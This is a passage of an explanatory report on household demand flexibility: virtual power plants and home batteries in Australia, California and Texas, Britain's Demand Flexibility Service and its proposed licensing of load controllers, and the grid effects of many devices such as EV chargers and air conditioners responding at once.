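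Home batteries have since spread much faster than virtual power plants. In August 2026 the energy minister, Chris Bowen, announced that a federal subsidy had paid for more than 500,000 batteries in barely a year, totalling 14,000 MWh, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s battery boom is reshaping the grid*. That is about 72 times what Hornsdale can store.

The ACCC (2026) examined these households in a June report on the NEM, using price data from retailers that serve 89% of residential customers. It estimated that about 24% of battery owners were in a virtual power plant, according to Renew Economy's *It's a really hard sell*. Only 7% of the 455 owners in Energy Consumers Australia's April 2026 survey said they were. The organisation suggests that differences in timing and method may explain part of the gap. Some members may also not know they belong to one, as happened with thermostats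 in Texas and Colorado.

The median annual bill was AU$762–1,093 lower for households in a virtual power plant than for ordinary customers, and AU$329–909 lower for those with solar and a battery alone. Joining would not necessarily save a household the difference, because members may have larger batteries or use electricity differently. The median direct credit from the operator was only about AU$55 a quarter. Over 60% of members' savings came from buying less electricity from the grid, which a battery can achieve without an aggregator.

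This helps explain why many owners see little reason to give up control. In the same survey, 36% of owners outside a virtual power plant said they didn't know enough about how one works, 29% worried about losing control and 26% didn't trust energy companies to manage their battery. Among those with no interest in joining, the main concerns were control (42%) and trust (40%). *Home battery owners need more flexibility to break resistance to VPPs* (Hannam, 2026) reports the same two concerns from a later survey by the advocacy group Rewiring Australia.

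But 27% had never received an offer, and 64% of all battery owners were at least somewhat interested in joining a virtual power plant. Some interested owners may have been unable to join one, because several of the 16 most popular battery brands did not work with any of the virtual power plants the ACCC sampled.

Households may also be more willing to join a virtual power plant when they first get a battery than later on. Robbie Campbell runs Plico, a Western Australian company that sells solar panels, a battery and membership of its virtual power plant as one package. He told Renew Economy's podcast that membership is "a really hard sell" once a household has paid for a battery and grown used to controlling it. He has a commercial interest in that view, but the South Australian fleet grew in a similar way. Its tenants had not bought a battery themselves, and they got the equipment and the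 aggregator together.

Batteries also help the grid without an aggregator. Households with batteries drew nearly 1 kW less from the grid during the evening peak in early 2026, AEMO's chief executive, Daniel Westerman, said, according to Renew Economy's *One in 17 Australian homes now has a solar battery* (2026). That is almost 600 MW across 600,000 homes, a larger effect than AEMO had expected from batteries that mostly followed their owners' settings. Coordination should add most during emergencies and rare price spikes, when a household's routine may leave stored energy unused. AEMO's main planning scenario still assumes that about 53% of battery owners will join a virtual power plant by 2050, which AEMO estimates would avoid AU$7.2 billion of investment.

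Customers who do join take on much of the risk. The ACCC found that operators have "significant discretion" over how they use a battery, according to Renew Economy's *Watchdog warns spike in home battery complaints could damage consumer trust*. Some contracts leave the customer more control. Ken Enderby, a retired teacher in Sydney, told The Straits Times that he could override his retailer's software and had earned nearly AU$800 from exports in 2025. An owner with a less generous contract may find it hard to switch if the battery works with few other operators. The ACCC therefore recommended that energy companies have a general legal duty to benefit their customers, so that households would not have to rely on reading the contract closely or switching.

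## Home-battery fleets in California and Texas

The eight fleets in AEMO's trial had 31 MW of batteries in total. In a scheduled test on the evening of 29 July 2025, home batteries in California supplied about 17 times as much power for two hours. California mostly calls on its home batteries outside the wholesale market's dispatch. Texas has brought home batteries into its wholesale market through a pilot that limits the total size of the fleets.

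### How California pays for home-battery power

The July test served two programmes, according to Latitude Media's *Running the numbers on Tesla and Sunrun’s massive California VPP test*. The Emergency Load Reduction Program pays customers who use less electricity during grid emergencies. Most of the tested batteries were enrolled in the other programme, Demand Side Grid Support (DSGS), which the California Energy Commission runs.

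Since 2025, DSGS events have started when the day-ahead electricity price passes $200 per MWh or the whole grid faces an emergency, according to pv magazine USA's *California’s home batteries are replacing gas plants and saving hundreds of millions* (2025). Participants earn between $62.10 and $82.80 a year for each kilowatt their batteries deliver.

Households may not receive all of that. Sunrun, which leases solar panels and batteries and acts as an aggregator, said it paid owners up to $150 per battery for a season. A battery delivering 5 kW would earn $310 to $414 at the DSGS rates. If the money goes through the aggregator, the aggregator may keep more than half, though it also has to recruit customers and run the software.

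### The test of 29 July 2025

In a California test, more than 100,000 home batteries delivered an average of 535 MW from 7 to 9 pm, or a little over 5 kW each. This is the consultancy Brattle's figure, as reported in pv magazine USA's *100,000 residential batteries in California tested as one distributed power plant* (2025). ESS News' *California home batteries replacing gas plants, saving hundreds of millions of dollars* gives 539 MW. Sunrun aggregated two-thirds of the batteries and Tesla the rest.

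Reports differ on who called the event. Balkan Green Energy News' *100,000 home batteries in California act as 500 MW power plant* (2025) credits several aggregators, while Solar Builder's *Brattle Group validates Sunrun VPP as planning-grade grid resource in California* describes a test coordinated with the Energy Commission, the utilities and the grid operator, CAISO. Both accounts could be true if the aggregators sent the commands at a time they had agreed with the other parties. Sunrun said the purpose was to prepare for heat waves in August and September.

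In *Virtual Power Plants Showed Up for Their Biggest Test Yet*, one participant told Inside Climate News that he could follow the event on Sunrun's app but noticed no other change in his home. The discharge was visible in CAISO's graph of demand, which is useful evidence because it does not depend on the aggregators' data. But statewide demand changes constantly, so a visible dip confirms a large response but not its exact size.

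### What an average of 535 MW leaves open

A two-hour average doesn't show whether output fell during that time. Fleets that delivered 600 MW in the first hour and 470 MW in the second would also average 535 MW, and an operator relying on them at 9 pm would need to know the second-hour figure. Solar Builder reports that Brattle found the performance consistent, which suggests that any decline was modest.

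An operator also needs to know how much of the enrolled capacity will deliver power. In a Brattle chart described by pv magazine USA, output rose from zero to nearly 70% of enrolled capacity within two hours. The chart may show an event other than the July test, so it is only a rough guide to that test.

A fleet could deliver only 70% of its rated power even if few of its batteries were faulty. Suppose each battery can deliver 5 kW and stores 10 kWh, of which the owner keeps 20% for power cuts. The remaining 8 kWh can supply 4 kW for two hours, or 80% of rated power. If one battery in eight is also offline, the fleet delivers 70%.

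Battery output also overstates the extra help the grid received, because many home batteries routinely discharge in the evening. If a battery would have delivered 1 kW anyway and the test raised that to 5 kW, the test added 4 kW. Across 100,000 homes, the batteries would deliver 500 MW, of which the test added 400 MW. A randomly chosen comparison group, as used in thermostat programmes, would show how much the batteries normally deliver.

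### A commissioned estimate and an uncertain budget

Tesla and Sunrun commissioned the Brattle analysis that Solar Builder calls independent, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Tesla, Sunrun hail ‘win-win for the household and the grid’* (2025). They also commissioned Brattle's study of the financial value of DSGS, according to Industrial News' *Up to $206m can be saved from California’s distributed power plant programme*. Both companies earn money from the programme, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

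Brattle expects that from 2025 to 2028, $178 million in payments to participants will replace between $220 million and $399 million that would otherwise go to gas plants. Payments make up about 90% of the programme's costs, so the total cost would be roughly $198 million and the net saving between about $22 million and just over $200 million. The "up to $206 million" reported in headlines is the top of the range, and the saving depends mostly on how much gas capacity the batteries replace.

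The state's 2025 budget cut $18 million from DSGS. Energy Central reported that the programme's funding was due to expire and that advocates feared the state would sideline it. An aggregator can hardly promise capacity for 2028 without knowing whether the programme will exist.

The wholesale market could also provide income. In August, Martucci (2026) reported in *California DER wholesale market participation could grow 2+ GW* that an advocate expected a proposed CAISO "accounting change" to bring more than 2,000 MW of home batteries and other small resources into the market. That is almost four times the output of the July test. California's utilities commission was also working on a related rule, but a regulatory expert thought it was unlikely to make a final decision before 2027.

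### How a fleet enters the Texas market

Texas's Public Utility Commission told ERCOT in 2022 to develop the Aggregate Distributed Energy Resource pilot, and the first fleet joined in August 2023. The current rules appear in Collins (2026), *Aggregate Distributed Energy Resource (ADER) Pilot Project*. A fleet must be able to change its output or consumption by at least 100 kW in total, and no single site may contribute more than 1 MW. In the standard version, all the homes must share a pricing zone, an electricity retailer and a local network company.

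The fleet's scheduling company lists every home and every device, including how much power each can deliver. The network company decides which homes may take part. It can reject a home for reasons of safety, reliability or regulation, refuse to join the pilot, or withdraw its consent with 30 days' notice. ERCOT also checks the list. Once admitted and tested, the fleet can offer energy in the five-minute dispatch and sell contingency and non-spinning reserve.

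ERCOT fitted home-battery fleets into its existing software by treating each fleet as a flexible consumer. A fleet's readings must always show consumption, even when the homes are exporting. If a fleet exports 8 MW, ERCOT might add a fixed 20 MW to the reading, so that the fleet appears to consume 12 MW. ERCOT avoided building a new system, but the adjusted readings do not directly show how much the batteries can charge and discharge.

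Since 2025, fleets that cannot adjust smoothly every five minutes have had a second way to take part. They can sell reserves and respond to a separate instruction, but they cannot offer energy in real time.

### Caps, paperwork and growth

| Date | Limit for energy | Limit for each reserve | Capacity qualified for energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 80 MW | 40 MW, non-spinning only | 9.4 MW |
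| May 2025 | 80 MW | 40 MW | 15.5 MW |
| August 2026 | 500 MW | 100 MW | 249 MW |

ERCOT doubled the energy limit to 160 MW in June 2025. In early 2026 it raised the limit again, from 200 MW to 500 MW, and let one scheduling company hold up to 90% of it, up from 50% (ERCOT notice, 2026). ERCOT staff can raise the limits without a board vote, in consultation with a committee of market participants.

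Experts told Utility Dive that the early limits had held the pilot back, even though ERCOT had approved only 38.3 of the available 80 MW as of May 2025, including fleets that had not yet qualified. In the first phase, no scheduling company could register more than 20% of the limit, or 16 MW, so a company deciding whether to recruit thousands of households had to consider how much it would be allowed to grow. King (2025), in *Aggregate Distributed Energy Resource (ADER) Pilot Project*, acknowledged participants' complaints that the limits were affecting recruitment.

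By August 2026, fleets had filled the whole limit for contingency reserve and about two-thirds of the limit for non-spinning reserve, according to ERCOT's *ADER Pilot Phase 4* (2026). They had used only half the limit for energy, but approvals were not keeping up with new installations. Base Power, a Texas company that installs and controls home batteries, wrote in its *ADER progress update* (2026) that it had brought 250 MW online in a year but had approval for only 100 MW of that to join the pilot. It was adding 35 MW a month, enough to fill the rest of the energy limit by itself in about seven months.

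Companies can still use batteries outside the pilot for arbitrage. Base Power does so as an electricity retailer, according to pv magazine USA's *Base Power takes first step into distributed energy storage market* (2026). CoServ, a Texas electricity cooperative, plans to control a separate 100 MW fleet of Base Power batteries, leaving at least 20% of each battery for household backup. The pilot's caps therefore limit the home-battery capacity that ERCOT can dispatch, but not the capacity that a company can control.

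### What a fleet has to prove

A fleet must pass tests of its data and of its ability to follow dispatch instructions and provide any reserves it offers for sale. The scheduling company sends ERCOT a reading for the whole fleet every two seconds. When the readings come from the batteries themselves, ERCOT checks them in two steps.

First, it compares the readings with records from the individual devices over eight hours. For fleets larger than 1 MW, the two must agree within 10% in each counted 15-minute interval; for smaller fleets, the limit is 50%. ERCOT ignores intervals when the fleet is nearly idle, because even a trivial error is then a large percentage of output. For example, if a 1 MW fleet delivers 10 kW and reports 12 kW, the 2 kW difference is a 20% error. ERCOT added this exclusion after finding flaws in the first version of the test.

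Both sets of data in the first step come from the company. In the second step, ERCOT tells the fleet to use a large part of its capacity for at least 15 minutes, then compares the change the fleet reports with readings the network company takes from household meters. A fleet that reports a change of 6 MW passes if the meters show 5.6 MW, an error of about 7%, but fails if they show 5.2 MW, an error of about 15%.

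The meters make this a real check on the company's data, but only on the total, so one battery that delivers too much can hide another that delivers nothing. ERCOT can ask for data from individual devices and repeat the checks later, which could catch a bad firmware update like those in South Australia.

The rules for everyday performance are weaker. They allow fleets a deviation of at least 2 MW, so a fleet smaller than that could ignore every instruction and still comply. Maggio (2023) noted in *Update from ERCOT on Status of Phase 1 of Pilot Program* that this was "clearly not the intent". The June 2026 rules still list the allowance as something ERCOT may reconsider. The allowance matters less for the bigger fleets now joining. ERCOT can also stop a fleet from selling reserves if the fleet keeps failing to perform.

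### Online half the time, dispatched one per cent

The first two fleets to qualify consisted of Tesla Powerwalls, and Bandera Electric Cooperative provided the third. Between December 2023 and May 2025 the number of qualified fleets rose only from two to three, while nine more were still going through registration and testing. ERCOT's 2025 report and its August 2026 update do not include the number of failed tests or the names of any companies that withdrew, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from paperwork and how much from technical problems.

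King's figures run from September 2023 to the start of January 2025. The fleets were online in about 55% of the five-minute intervals and received dispatch instructions in about 1%. They mostly asked for higher prices than the market was paying, so the low figure doesn't mean that they failed to respond. ERCOT had few opportunities to watch them, since the 2,541 intervals with instructions add up to about 212 hours across all the fleets. ERCOT considered it "somewhat premature" to draw fundamental conclusions.

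The pilot has grown about sixteenfold since then, but most of the newer evidence on its performance comes from companies. Base Power says its fleets operate around the clock and follow instructions as closely as ERCOT expects of large plants. If true, this is encouraging, and ERCOT has much of the data needed to check it.

### Homes on the wrong side of a bottleneck

The pilot has also exposed a problem that would remain even if the batteries worked perfectly. When a transmission line is overloaded, ERCOT's dispatch engine uses each plant's shift factor, which is the change in the line's flow for each extra megawatt the plant produces. For home fleets, the engine uses an average shift factor for the whole pricing zone, which may cover a large part of Texas.

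Suppose that, based on the zone's average, each megawatt from a fleet should take 0.1 MW off an overloaded line. ERCOT asks for 20 MW and expects the line's load to fall by 2 MW. But if the homes are on the wrong side of the bottleneck and each megawatt actually adds 0.05 MW to the line, the 20 MW will increase the overload by 1 MW.

King compared the zone averages with estimates based on where the homes were. For the two Tesla fleets, the largest differences were about 0.03 and 0.07. For a fleet registered under the name Boerne, the difference reached 0.76, and the estimate and the zone average had opposite signs. Such errors could do little harm with only a few megawatts in each fleet, but they would matter much more for fleets of hundreds of megawatts.

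ERCOT has proposed a fourth phase to address this, with a board vote planned for December 2026. A company could combine all its participating home batteries below one substation transformer into a single resource, which ERCOT would dispatch according to its actual location. These fleets could not sell reserves at first, and would still earn the zone's average price. A fleet that relieved a severe local bottleneck might therefore earn no more than one elsewhere in the zone.

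ERCOT would also see how much energy the batteries held. The current pilot does not provide this data live, though ERCOT uses it to check large batteries' reserves. Without it, ERCOT could receive accurate output readings from a home fleet that is about to run out.

The pilot will remain separate from ERCOT's permanent rules for at least the rest of 2026. El-Madhoun (2026) explained in *ADER Transition from Pilot to Protocols* that ERCOT preferred to settle the main design questions first. The consultancy Charles River Associates expects technical and participation problems to slow wider use, according to ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026).

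### How much the evidence can bear

| | California's DSGS programme | Texas pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a discharge | A high day-ahead price, an emergency or a planned test | ERCOT's instruction, based on the fleet's offer |
| What the operator can observe | A fall in statewide demand, as in the July test | The fleet's total output every two seconds, but not its stored energy |
| How the fleet proves its response | Payment depends on capacity delivered | Tests against device records and household meters |
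| Main evidence so far | One large planned test, analysed for the aggregators | Long availability, few instructions and no published failure rate |

Aggregators in California have made a very large number of home batteries discharge together. This is easier in a planned test, when they can make sure the batteries are full and the software is ready, than on the third hot evening in a row, when a storm may be approaching and owners may be keeping more energy for a power cut.

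A single successful test is also weak evidence of reliability. A fleet that delivers what it promised on only 80% of evenings has an 80% chance of passing one test, but only about an 11% chance of passing ten in a row if each evening's result is independent. Ten unannounced tests would therefore be much more convincing than one bigger test, especially if the aggregators had to state beforehand how much they would deliver.

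AEMO's trial was far smaller, but its evidence is in some ways better because AEMO published the three occasions when a fleet fell short, the causes, and the errors in the fleets' forecasts. Texas is well placed to produce a similar record on a larger scale. For each instruction, ERCOT could publish how much it asked for, how much the household meters recorded, and whether the fleet stayed within its allowance. If the record included failures, other operators could learn from them before their own fleets grew as large.

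## Flexible household demand in the United Kingdom

Britain's national scheme for flexible household demand began by paying people to switch things off themselves at set times. Suppliers now also run software that decides when customers' electric cars charge. The government plans to require a licence from companies that control household devices in this way.

### Paying people to use less

NESO, the British system operator, launched the Demand Flexibility Service in November 2022, amid widespread news warnings about blackouts. Ofgem (2026), the energy regulator for Great Britain, says the service gave the operator extra help when forecasts showed too little supply to meet demand.

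NESO reaches households through suppliers and aggregators. It announces when it wants lower demand, and these companies offer reductions at a price. Those whose offers it accepts then ask their customers to take part. In the first winter, a home needed only a smart meter to join, could take part through a company other than its own supplier, and faced no penalty for doing nothing.

NESO guaranteed the companies a price, and each company decided what to offer its customers. Of the 22 events in winter 2022–23, 20 were tests. In the two real events, on 23 and 24 January 2023, companies could bid above the guaranteed price, and they asked for between £3,300 and £6,500 per MWh, according to Carbon Brief's *How Great Britain's Demand Flexibility Service is cutting costs and CO2 emissions*.

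As with thermostats, the saving is measured against a baseline, an estimate of the home's normal use. NESO spent an average of about £3,360 per MWh that winter, so a household's saving of 0.4 kWh during an event was worth about £1.35, which the company and the household shared.

### How much people cut

About 1.6 million households and businesses took part in the Demand Flexibility Service's first winter and used 3,300 MWh less electricity, according to the Centre for Sustainable Energy's *Household engagement with the Demand Flexibility Service 2022/23* (2023). Octopus Energy's customers supplied about half of that reduction. An analysis by the Centre for Net Zero, a research group that Octopus set up, found that some 700,000 Octopus customers joined and that those who opted in to an event cut their use by 40%, according to UKERC's *Demand meeting supply*. People who opt in are likely to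 be the keenest, so the average household would probably cut less.

Octopus Energy's *Consumer flexibility ready to replace coal* estimates that the 17.3 million British homes with smart meters could supply over 2.1 GW. This assumes they would all match the company's average in the live events, which was 177 MW from a base of 1.4 million smart meters, or about 126 watts per meter. But Octopus led the trials on which NESO based the service, and other companies' customers may be less enthusiastic.

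These results show how much people cut, but not whether each company delivered what it had forecast. Forecast accuracy matters to an operator short of power, which has to decide how many power stations to keep ready. Companies also had less reason to forecast cautiously in the first winter, when there were no penalties. The consultancy ERM studied the meter readings of about 139,000 customers of three other suppliers for NESO's *The Demand Flexibility Service Smart Meter Data Evaluation*. This makes the evidence less dependent on Octopus, but the study examines how households responded, not how well companies predicted the total.

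### From emergency measure to routine purchase

By the winter of 2024/25, NESO expected to have enough supply and no longer needed the service for emergencies. On 27 November 2024 it made the service a year-round "merit-based" tool, so reductions in household demand now compete with other ways of balancing the grid. The amounts NESO paid clearly reflect this change.

| Winter | Signed up | Reduction | Spending | Average per MWh |
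|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 1.6 million households and businesses | 3,300 MWh | £11.1 million | £3,360 |
| 2023/24 | 2.6 million meters | 3,759 MWh | £11.9 million | £3,170 |
| 2024/25 | Over 2.3 million meters | 3,918 MWh | £1.2 million | £306 |

The spending for the first two winters and the sign-ups come from NESO's *Demand Flexibility Service* (2026). The 2024/25 results come from NESO's *Pembroke project marks latest milestone in clean grid*. The averages come from dividing one by the other. NESO used the service 44 times in the third winter, typically with four to six hours' notice, according to *How consumer led flexibility works* (2026) by the trade body Energy UK.

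At the new average, the household that saved 0.4 kWh would share about 12p with its supplier. Lower prices therefore favour automation, because few people will rearrange their evening for that amount, but software can delay a car's charging without any effort from the household.

Since April 2026 NESO has also paid customers to use more electricity when there is too much of it. It cut the smallest offer it accepts from 1 MW to 0.1 MW, according to SmartestEnergy's *New tools for demand flexibility service*. At Octopus's average of 126 watts per home, a company would need about 800 homes to reach the new minimum, but 15 cars charging at 7 kW would be enough.

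NESO is also extending the service to network constraints, which arise when power lines cannot carry all the available electricity. Its *Additional tools added to Demand Flexibility Service* reports 73 requests over 68 days since the April changes and forecasts savings of about £391,000 compared with alternatives such as power stations. This saving is about £5,400 per request, so the service remains a small part of balancing the grid.

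### Letting the supplier charge the car

Octopus launched its Intelligent Octopus Go tariff in early 2022. The customer sets preferences in an app, such as when the car must be ready and how full its battery should be. Octopus's software, Kraken, then schedules the charging.

Suppose a driver plugs in at 6 pm and needs another 21 kWh by 7 am. With a 7 kW charger, this takes three hours, so the software has ten hours to spare. It can pick the three cheapest hours and change the plan if the forecast changes, but if it hasn't started by 4 am, it has to charge continuously to meet the deadline. If the driver needed 84 kWh, charging would take 12 of the 13 hours and leave almost no choice.

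The driver's deadline and charge level therefore limit what the software can do. They also make delayed charging easier to accept than a warmer house, because most drivers won't care when the car charged if it is ready in the morning.

By May 2024 the tariff covered 150,000 cars and 1 GW of "shiftable" capacity, according to Octopus Energy's *Intelligent Octopus Go speeds past 1GW of shiftable energy* (2024). That is 6.7 kW per car, close to the full power of a home charger. Octopus could therefore cut demand by 1 GW only if every car were charging at the time. If one in ten were charging, stopping them would cut demand by 100 MW.

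Kraken (2025) later claimed more than 2 GW from over 500,000 devices. That total includes home batteries and heat pumps, so it does not show how many British cars had joined. Both announcements describe connected capacity, which is easier to increase than the response available at a particular moment.

Octopus says the average customer saves £600 a year compared with a standard tariff. The government estimates the saving from smart charging at home at £330. Part of Octopus's figure comes from the tariff's six cheap hours each night, and a driver with an ordinary timer could save money on any tariff with a cheap night rate, so the £600 includes savings that do not depend on the software.

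### Live readings for the Balancing Mechanism

The Balancing Mechanism is NESO's real-time market, in which it pays power stations, batteries and flexible customers to change their planned output or consumption. The control room needs live readings so that it can call on another unit if one hasn't responded. The Demand Flexibility Service can use smart-meter readings collected afterwards, because it uses them to work out payments.

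Those readings are easy to provide from a large power station but expensive from thousands of chargers. In December 2025 NESO announced that it would relax its requirements for fleets of devices smaller than 1 MW, according to Drax's *Demand Side Flexibility gets a winter boost*. From early 2026 it planned to accept readings less accurate, less frequent and slower to arrive.

There is a good argument for accepting less accurate readings from small devices, because random errors mostly cancel when many readings are added together. If 1,000 chargers each draw 7 kW and their meters have typical random errors of 5%, the typical error in the 7 MW total is only about 0.16%, or 11 kW. But a software fault that makes every meter read 5% high would make the total 350 kW too high. NESO could guard against this by comparing the fleet's readings with separate household meters, as ERCOT does in Texas.

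Slower readings are harder to make up for, because even an accurate fleet average may arrive too late for the control room to replace a response that failed.

### Who would need a licence

The government wants 10–12 GW of flexible demand from households and businesses by 2030, up from about 2.5 GW in 2023. The policy document *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, August 2026) sets out how the government would license the companies involved. The licence would cover private electric cars and their chargers, electric heating and home batteries in England, Scotland and Wales.

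A company would need a licence if it signs contracts with customers to control these devices, or if it acts as a "load controller". A load controller creates the signals that control a device, or changes another company's signals in order to alter their effect. DESNZ gives several examples:

| What the company does | Load controller? |
|---|---|
| Tells a car charger to stop until midnight and start again at 1 am | Yes |
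| Tells an appliance not to exceed 5 kW between 5 and 7 pm | Yes |
| Changes the power or times in another company's instruction | Yes |
| Sends out prices or weather data and leaves the response to the appliance | No |
| Passes on messages without changing their effect | No |
| Sends a firmware update that does not change how an appliance responds to control | No |

A company that only asks customers by message to delay their washing would not be controlling a device, so this part of the Demand Flexibility Service would fall outside the licence.

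DESNZ's definition of a load controller covers changes to a signal only if the company makes them in order to alter the signal's effect. A manufacturer might therefore not count as a load controller if its firmware update changes a device's response by accident, as updates did at Hornsdale and in South Australia's home batteries. One organisation responding to the consultation wanted the licence to cover software and firmware updates.

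### Exemptions by purpose and size

DESNZ also proposed a licence exemption for companies that control devices only for the customer's benefit. The exemption would not apply if the company trades in the wholesale market, sells services to NESO or a local network company, or has a contract letting someone else use its control of the devices for those purposes. An aggregator in the Balancing Mechanism would therefore need a licence, but a manufacturer would not need one if its cloud software charged a million batteries at the cheapest times only to cut their owners' bills.

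DESNZ argues that the licence should focus on services that directly support the electricity system, and that wider rules could discourage useful features. This makes sense for consumer contracts but less so for grid stability, because a faulty instruction to a million batteries could cause the same disturbance whether it was meant to help NESO or to lower bills.

The government has not decided whether to exempt small companies as well. It is considering a limit of 1, 5, 10 or 35 MW on the combined maximum power of the devices a company controls. At the highest limit, a company could control about 5,250 car chargers or 10,500 heat pumps without a licence. DESNZ's analysis suggests that complying could cost some small companies more than 10% of their revenue, though the department admits that its evidence is limited. The government could also limit the exemption to companies that control devices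 and still require a licence from those that sign up customers, so that every customer would have the same protection.

DESNZ expects a failure or cyberattack at one small company to have brief, local effects. The risk is greater if the devices are close together, since a few thousand chargers in one town could overload local equipment. A rule for such clusters would have to come in a later phase. Comments on the exemptions closed on 7 September 2026.

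### Security, stability and customers

Cyber-security duties would depend on how much power a company controls. Companies controlling less than 300 MW would have to meet a tailored version of the government's Cyber Assessment Framework, and would have 18 months from March 2028 to show compliance. Larger companies could come under the stricter regulations for operators of essential services. At DESNZ's rate for chargers, 300 MW is about 45,000 chargers. Octopus claims 1 GW, more than three times the threshold.

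The duties on grid stability are less settled. Load controllers would have to join the codes that govern Britain's transmission and distribution networks, but DESNZ is leaving the requirements to the organisations that run those codes. Some of the companies consulted objected to signing up before they could see the rules. DESNZ will let companies apply for a licence before signing up, as long as they confirm that they intend to comply.

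Companies would also have to carry out a "load control check", considering how their instructions could affect appliances and the wider grid, using trusted data and looking for irregularities. Such a check might have caught the misplaced decimal point that weakened an Australian fleet's response. Critics thought the duty to prevent "unintended or adverse consequences" was too vague. DESNZ kept the check but said it would expect only reasonable steps against foreseeable risks.

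Companies that sign up customers would have to treat them fairly, explain the service clearly, take extra care with vulnerable people, and let customers leave without a disproportionate exit fee. Customers could take complaints to the Energy Ombudsman. The technical standard DESNZ is developing also describes appliances as following instructions "subject to safety and consumer over-ride". If the final version keeps that condition, it should prevent a lockout like the one in Colorado. British chargers already have one built-in safeguard, a random delay, which the next section covers.

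### A licence by default

As of August 2026, the government planned to put the regulations before Parliament that autumn, open applications in March 2027 and make the licence compulsory in March 2028. Until then, companies can control household devices without one.

Companies worried that they would have to suspend their services if the regulator took too long to license them. Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026) therefore introduces "tacit authorisation", which automatically gives a company a licence if Ofgem has not processed its application within nine months. DESNZ reports that Ofgem is confident of meeting this deadline. If Ofgem misses it, however, a company could gain permission to control hundreds of megawatts before Ofgem had finished checking whether it was fit to do so.

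## Many devices responding at once

Britain's proposed licences would regulate one company at a time, but devices belonging to unconnected companies can still act together if they respond to the same signal. Car chargers may all start at 10 pm, when a cheap night tariff begins. Air conditioners that a utility has held back may all restart when it releases them. Devices that follow a changing price can also move that price, then respond to the change.

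### A hundred thousand chargers at ten o'clock

Suppose 100,000 cars plug in during the evening. Each has a 7 kW charger and needs 21 kWh, or three hours of charging. Electricity is cheap from 10 pm to 6 am. If every charger starts at exactly 10 pm, demand jumps by 700 MW.

For the grid, this is much like suddenly losing a 700 MW power station. Operators keep reserves for the loss of a large plant, so they could probably cope. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* compares sudden changes of 1,500 to 1,800 MW to a large nuclear plant. About 215,000 of these chargers would add up to 1,500 MW. Octopus's smart tariff alone had about 70% of that number of cars by May 2024, though its software can spread out their charging.

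Britain's 2021 smart-charger regulations require new home chargers to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before starting. The table compares this with two ways of spreading the same charging more widely.

| How the chargers start | Fastest rise in demand | Highest demand |
|---|---|---|
| All at 10 pm | 700 MW at once | 700 MW |
| After a random delay of up to ten minutes | 70 MW a minute | 700 MW |
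| At a random time between 10 pm and 3 am | 2.3 MW a minute | 420 MW |
| On a central schedule that fills the night evenly | As slow as the scheduler chooses | 263 MW |

A delay of up to ten minutes postpones each driver's charging by five minutes on average and gives other plants time to increase their output, but it doesn't lower the peak, because each car charges for much longer than ten minutes. Spreading the starts over five hours lowers the peak because no more than three-fifths of the cars then charge at the same time. Drivers pay the same price, but their cars are more likely to be uncharged if someone needs them at midnight.

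### Car charging in Alberta

The peak matters most on local wires. The last transformer before the customer often serves fewer than a dozen homes, and a few chargers can overload it. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, describe a field experiment with 202 electric cars in the Canadian province of Alberta. They use an old formula for the capacity a transformer needs:

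capacity = Σ (average peak demand + m × K × σ)

The sum runs over the homes. Here σ is how much a home's demand varies, m is a safety margin, and K measures how closely the home's variations coincide with those of the whole group. For ten homes that each average 2 kW, with a σ of 3 kW and an m of 2, the transformer needs 39 kW of capacity if the homes vary independently (K is about 0.32) and 80 kW if they all vary together (K is 1).

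Bailey and colleagues randomly divided the cars into three groups in July 2023. Owners of the 70 cars in the time-of-use group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 am and 2 pm or between 10 pm and 6 am. Owners of another 70 earned the same payment at any hour but let software control when their cars charged. The remaining 62 cars stayed on a flat price. Few real streets had enough electric cars for the test, so the researchers assigned the cars to imaginary transformers, usually ten cars each, and added the typical demand of ten homes.

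| | Time-of-use payments | Managed charging |
|---|---|---|
| Charging in peak hours | 48% lower | 11% lower, not statistically significant |
| Charging in off-peak hours | 54% higher | 13% higher, not statistically significant |
| Overloading in peak hours | 70% lower | 66% lower |
| Overloading in off-peak hours | 133% higher | 20% lower, not statistically significant |
| Average maximum demand on a transformer, compared with the flat-price group | 24% higher | 17% lower |

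The time-of-use payments moved charging out of the evening, as intended, but many cars then started charging soon after 10 pm. This caused larger overloads than the evening ones it replaced. Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026) describes the same habit among American drivers, who generally schedule charging to begin soon after the expensive hours end.

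Managed charging protected the transformers by staggering when cars charged. But overall it moved little charging out of the evening, so an operator short of power at 6 pm would have gained more from the time-of-use payments. Software could be set to both stagger charging and move it out of the evening, but the experiment did not test this.

The overload figures, unlike the 24% and 17% figures, depend on the capacities the researchers chose for the imaginary transformers, which they made tight more often than loose. Real neighbours may also have more similar routines than drivers scattered across a province. When the researchers grouped similar drivers together, overloads became more frequent under both the flat price and the time-of-use payments, but the extra effect of the payments stayed about the same.

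Drivers overrode the managed schedule 44 times in 5,743 sessions. But 20 of the 70 managed cars left the experiment, compared with nine in the time-of-use group and three in the flat-price group. Nine of the 20 were Teslas that lost their connection after the software's repeated requests led to password errors. Some of their owners might have reconnected if they had liked the programme more. Bailey and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis assuming that every car that left had charged like a car on the flat price, and the reduction in evening overloading shrank by only about a seventh.

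### Air conditioners after an event

A demand response event can create a new peak when it ends. Suppose 100,000 homes have air conditioners that each draw 3 kW. On a hot afternoon each runs about half the time, and because they switch on and off at different moments, their total demand stays near 150 MW. A utility raises their set points by 4°F for three hours. When it restores the old settings, every house is too warm, so every air conditioner runs continuously. If the houses take an hour to cool, demand stays at 300 MW, twice its normal level, for that hour.

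Real homes would be less uniform, because some customers will have overridden the event and some houses will cool faster than others. The rebound also does little harm if the event ends late enough for other demand to have fallen.

The utility can release the homes in groups. With five equal groups released half an hour apart, at most two groups are recovering at any moment, and total demand peaks at about 210 MW, but the last group stays warm for two extra hours. A utility that promises customers a maximum of three hours would have to start and end some groups' events earlier, which leaves a smaller reduction at the beginning and end of the overall event.

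### When the response moves the price

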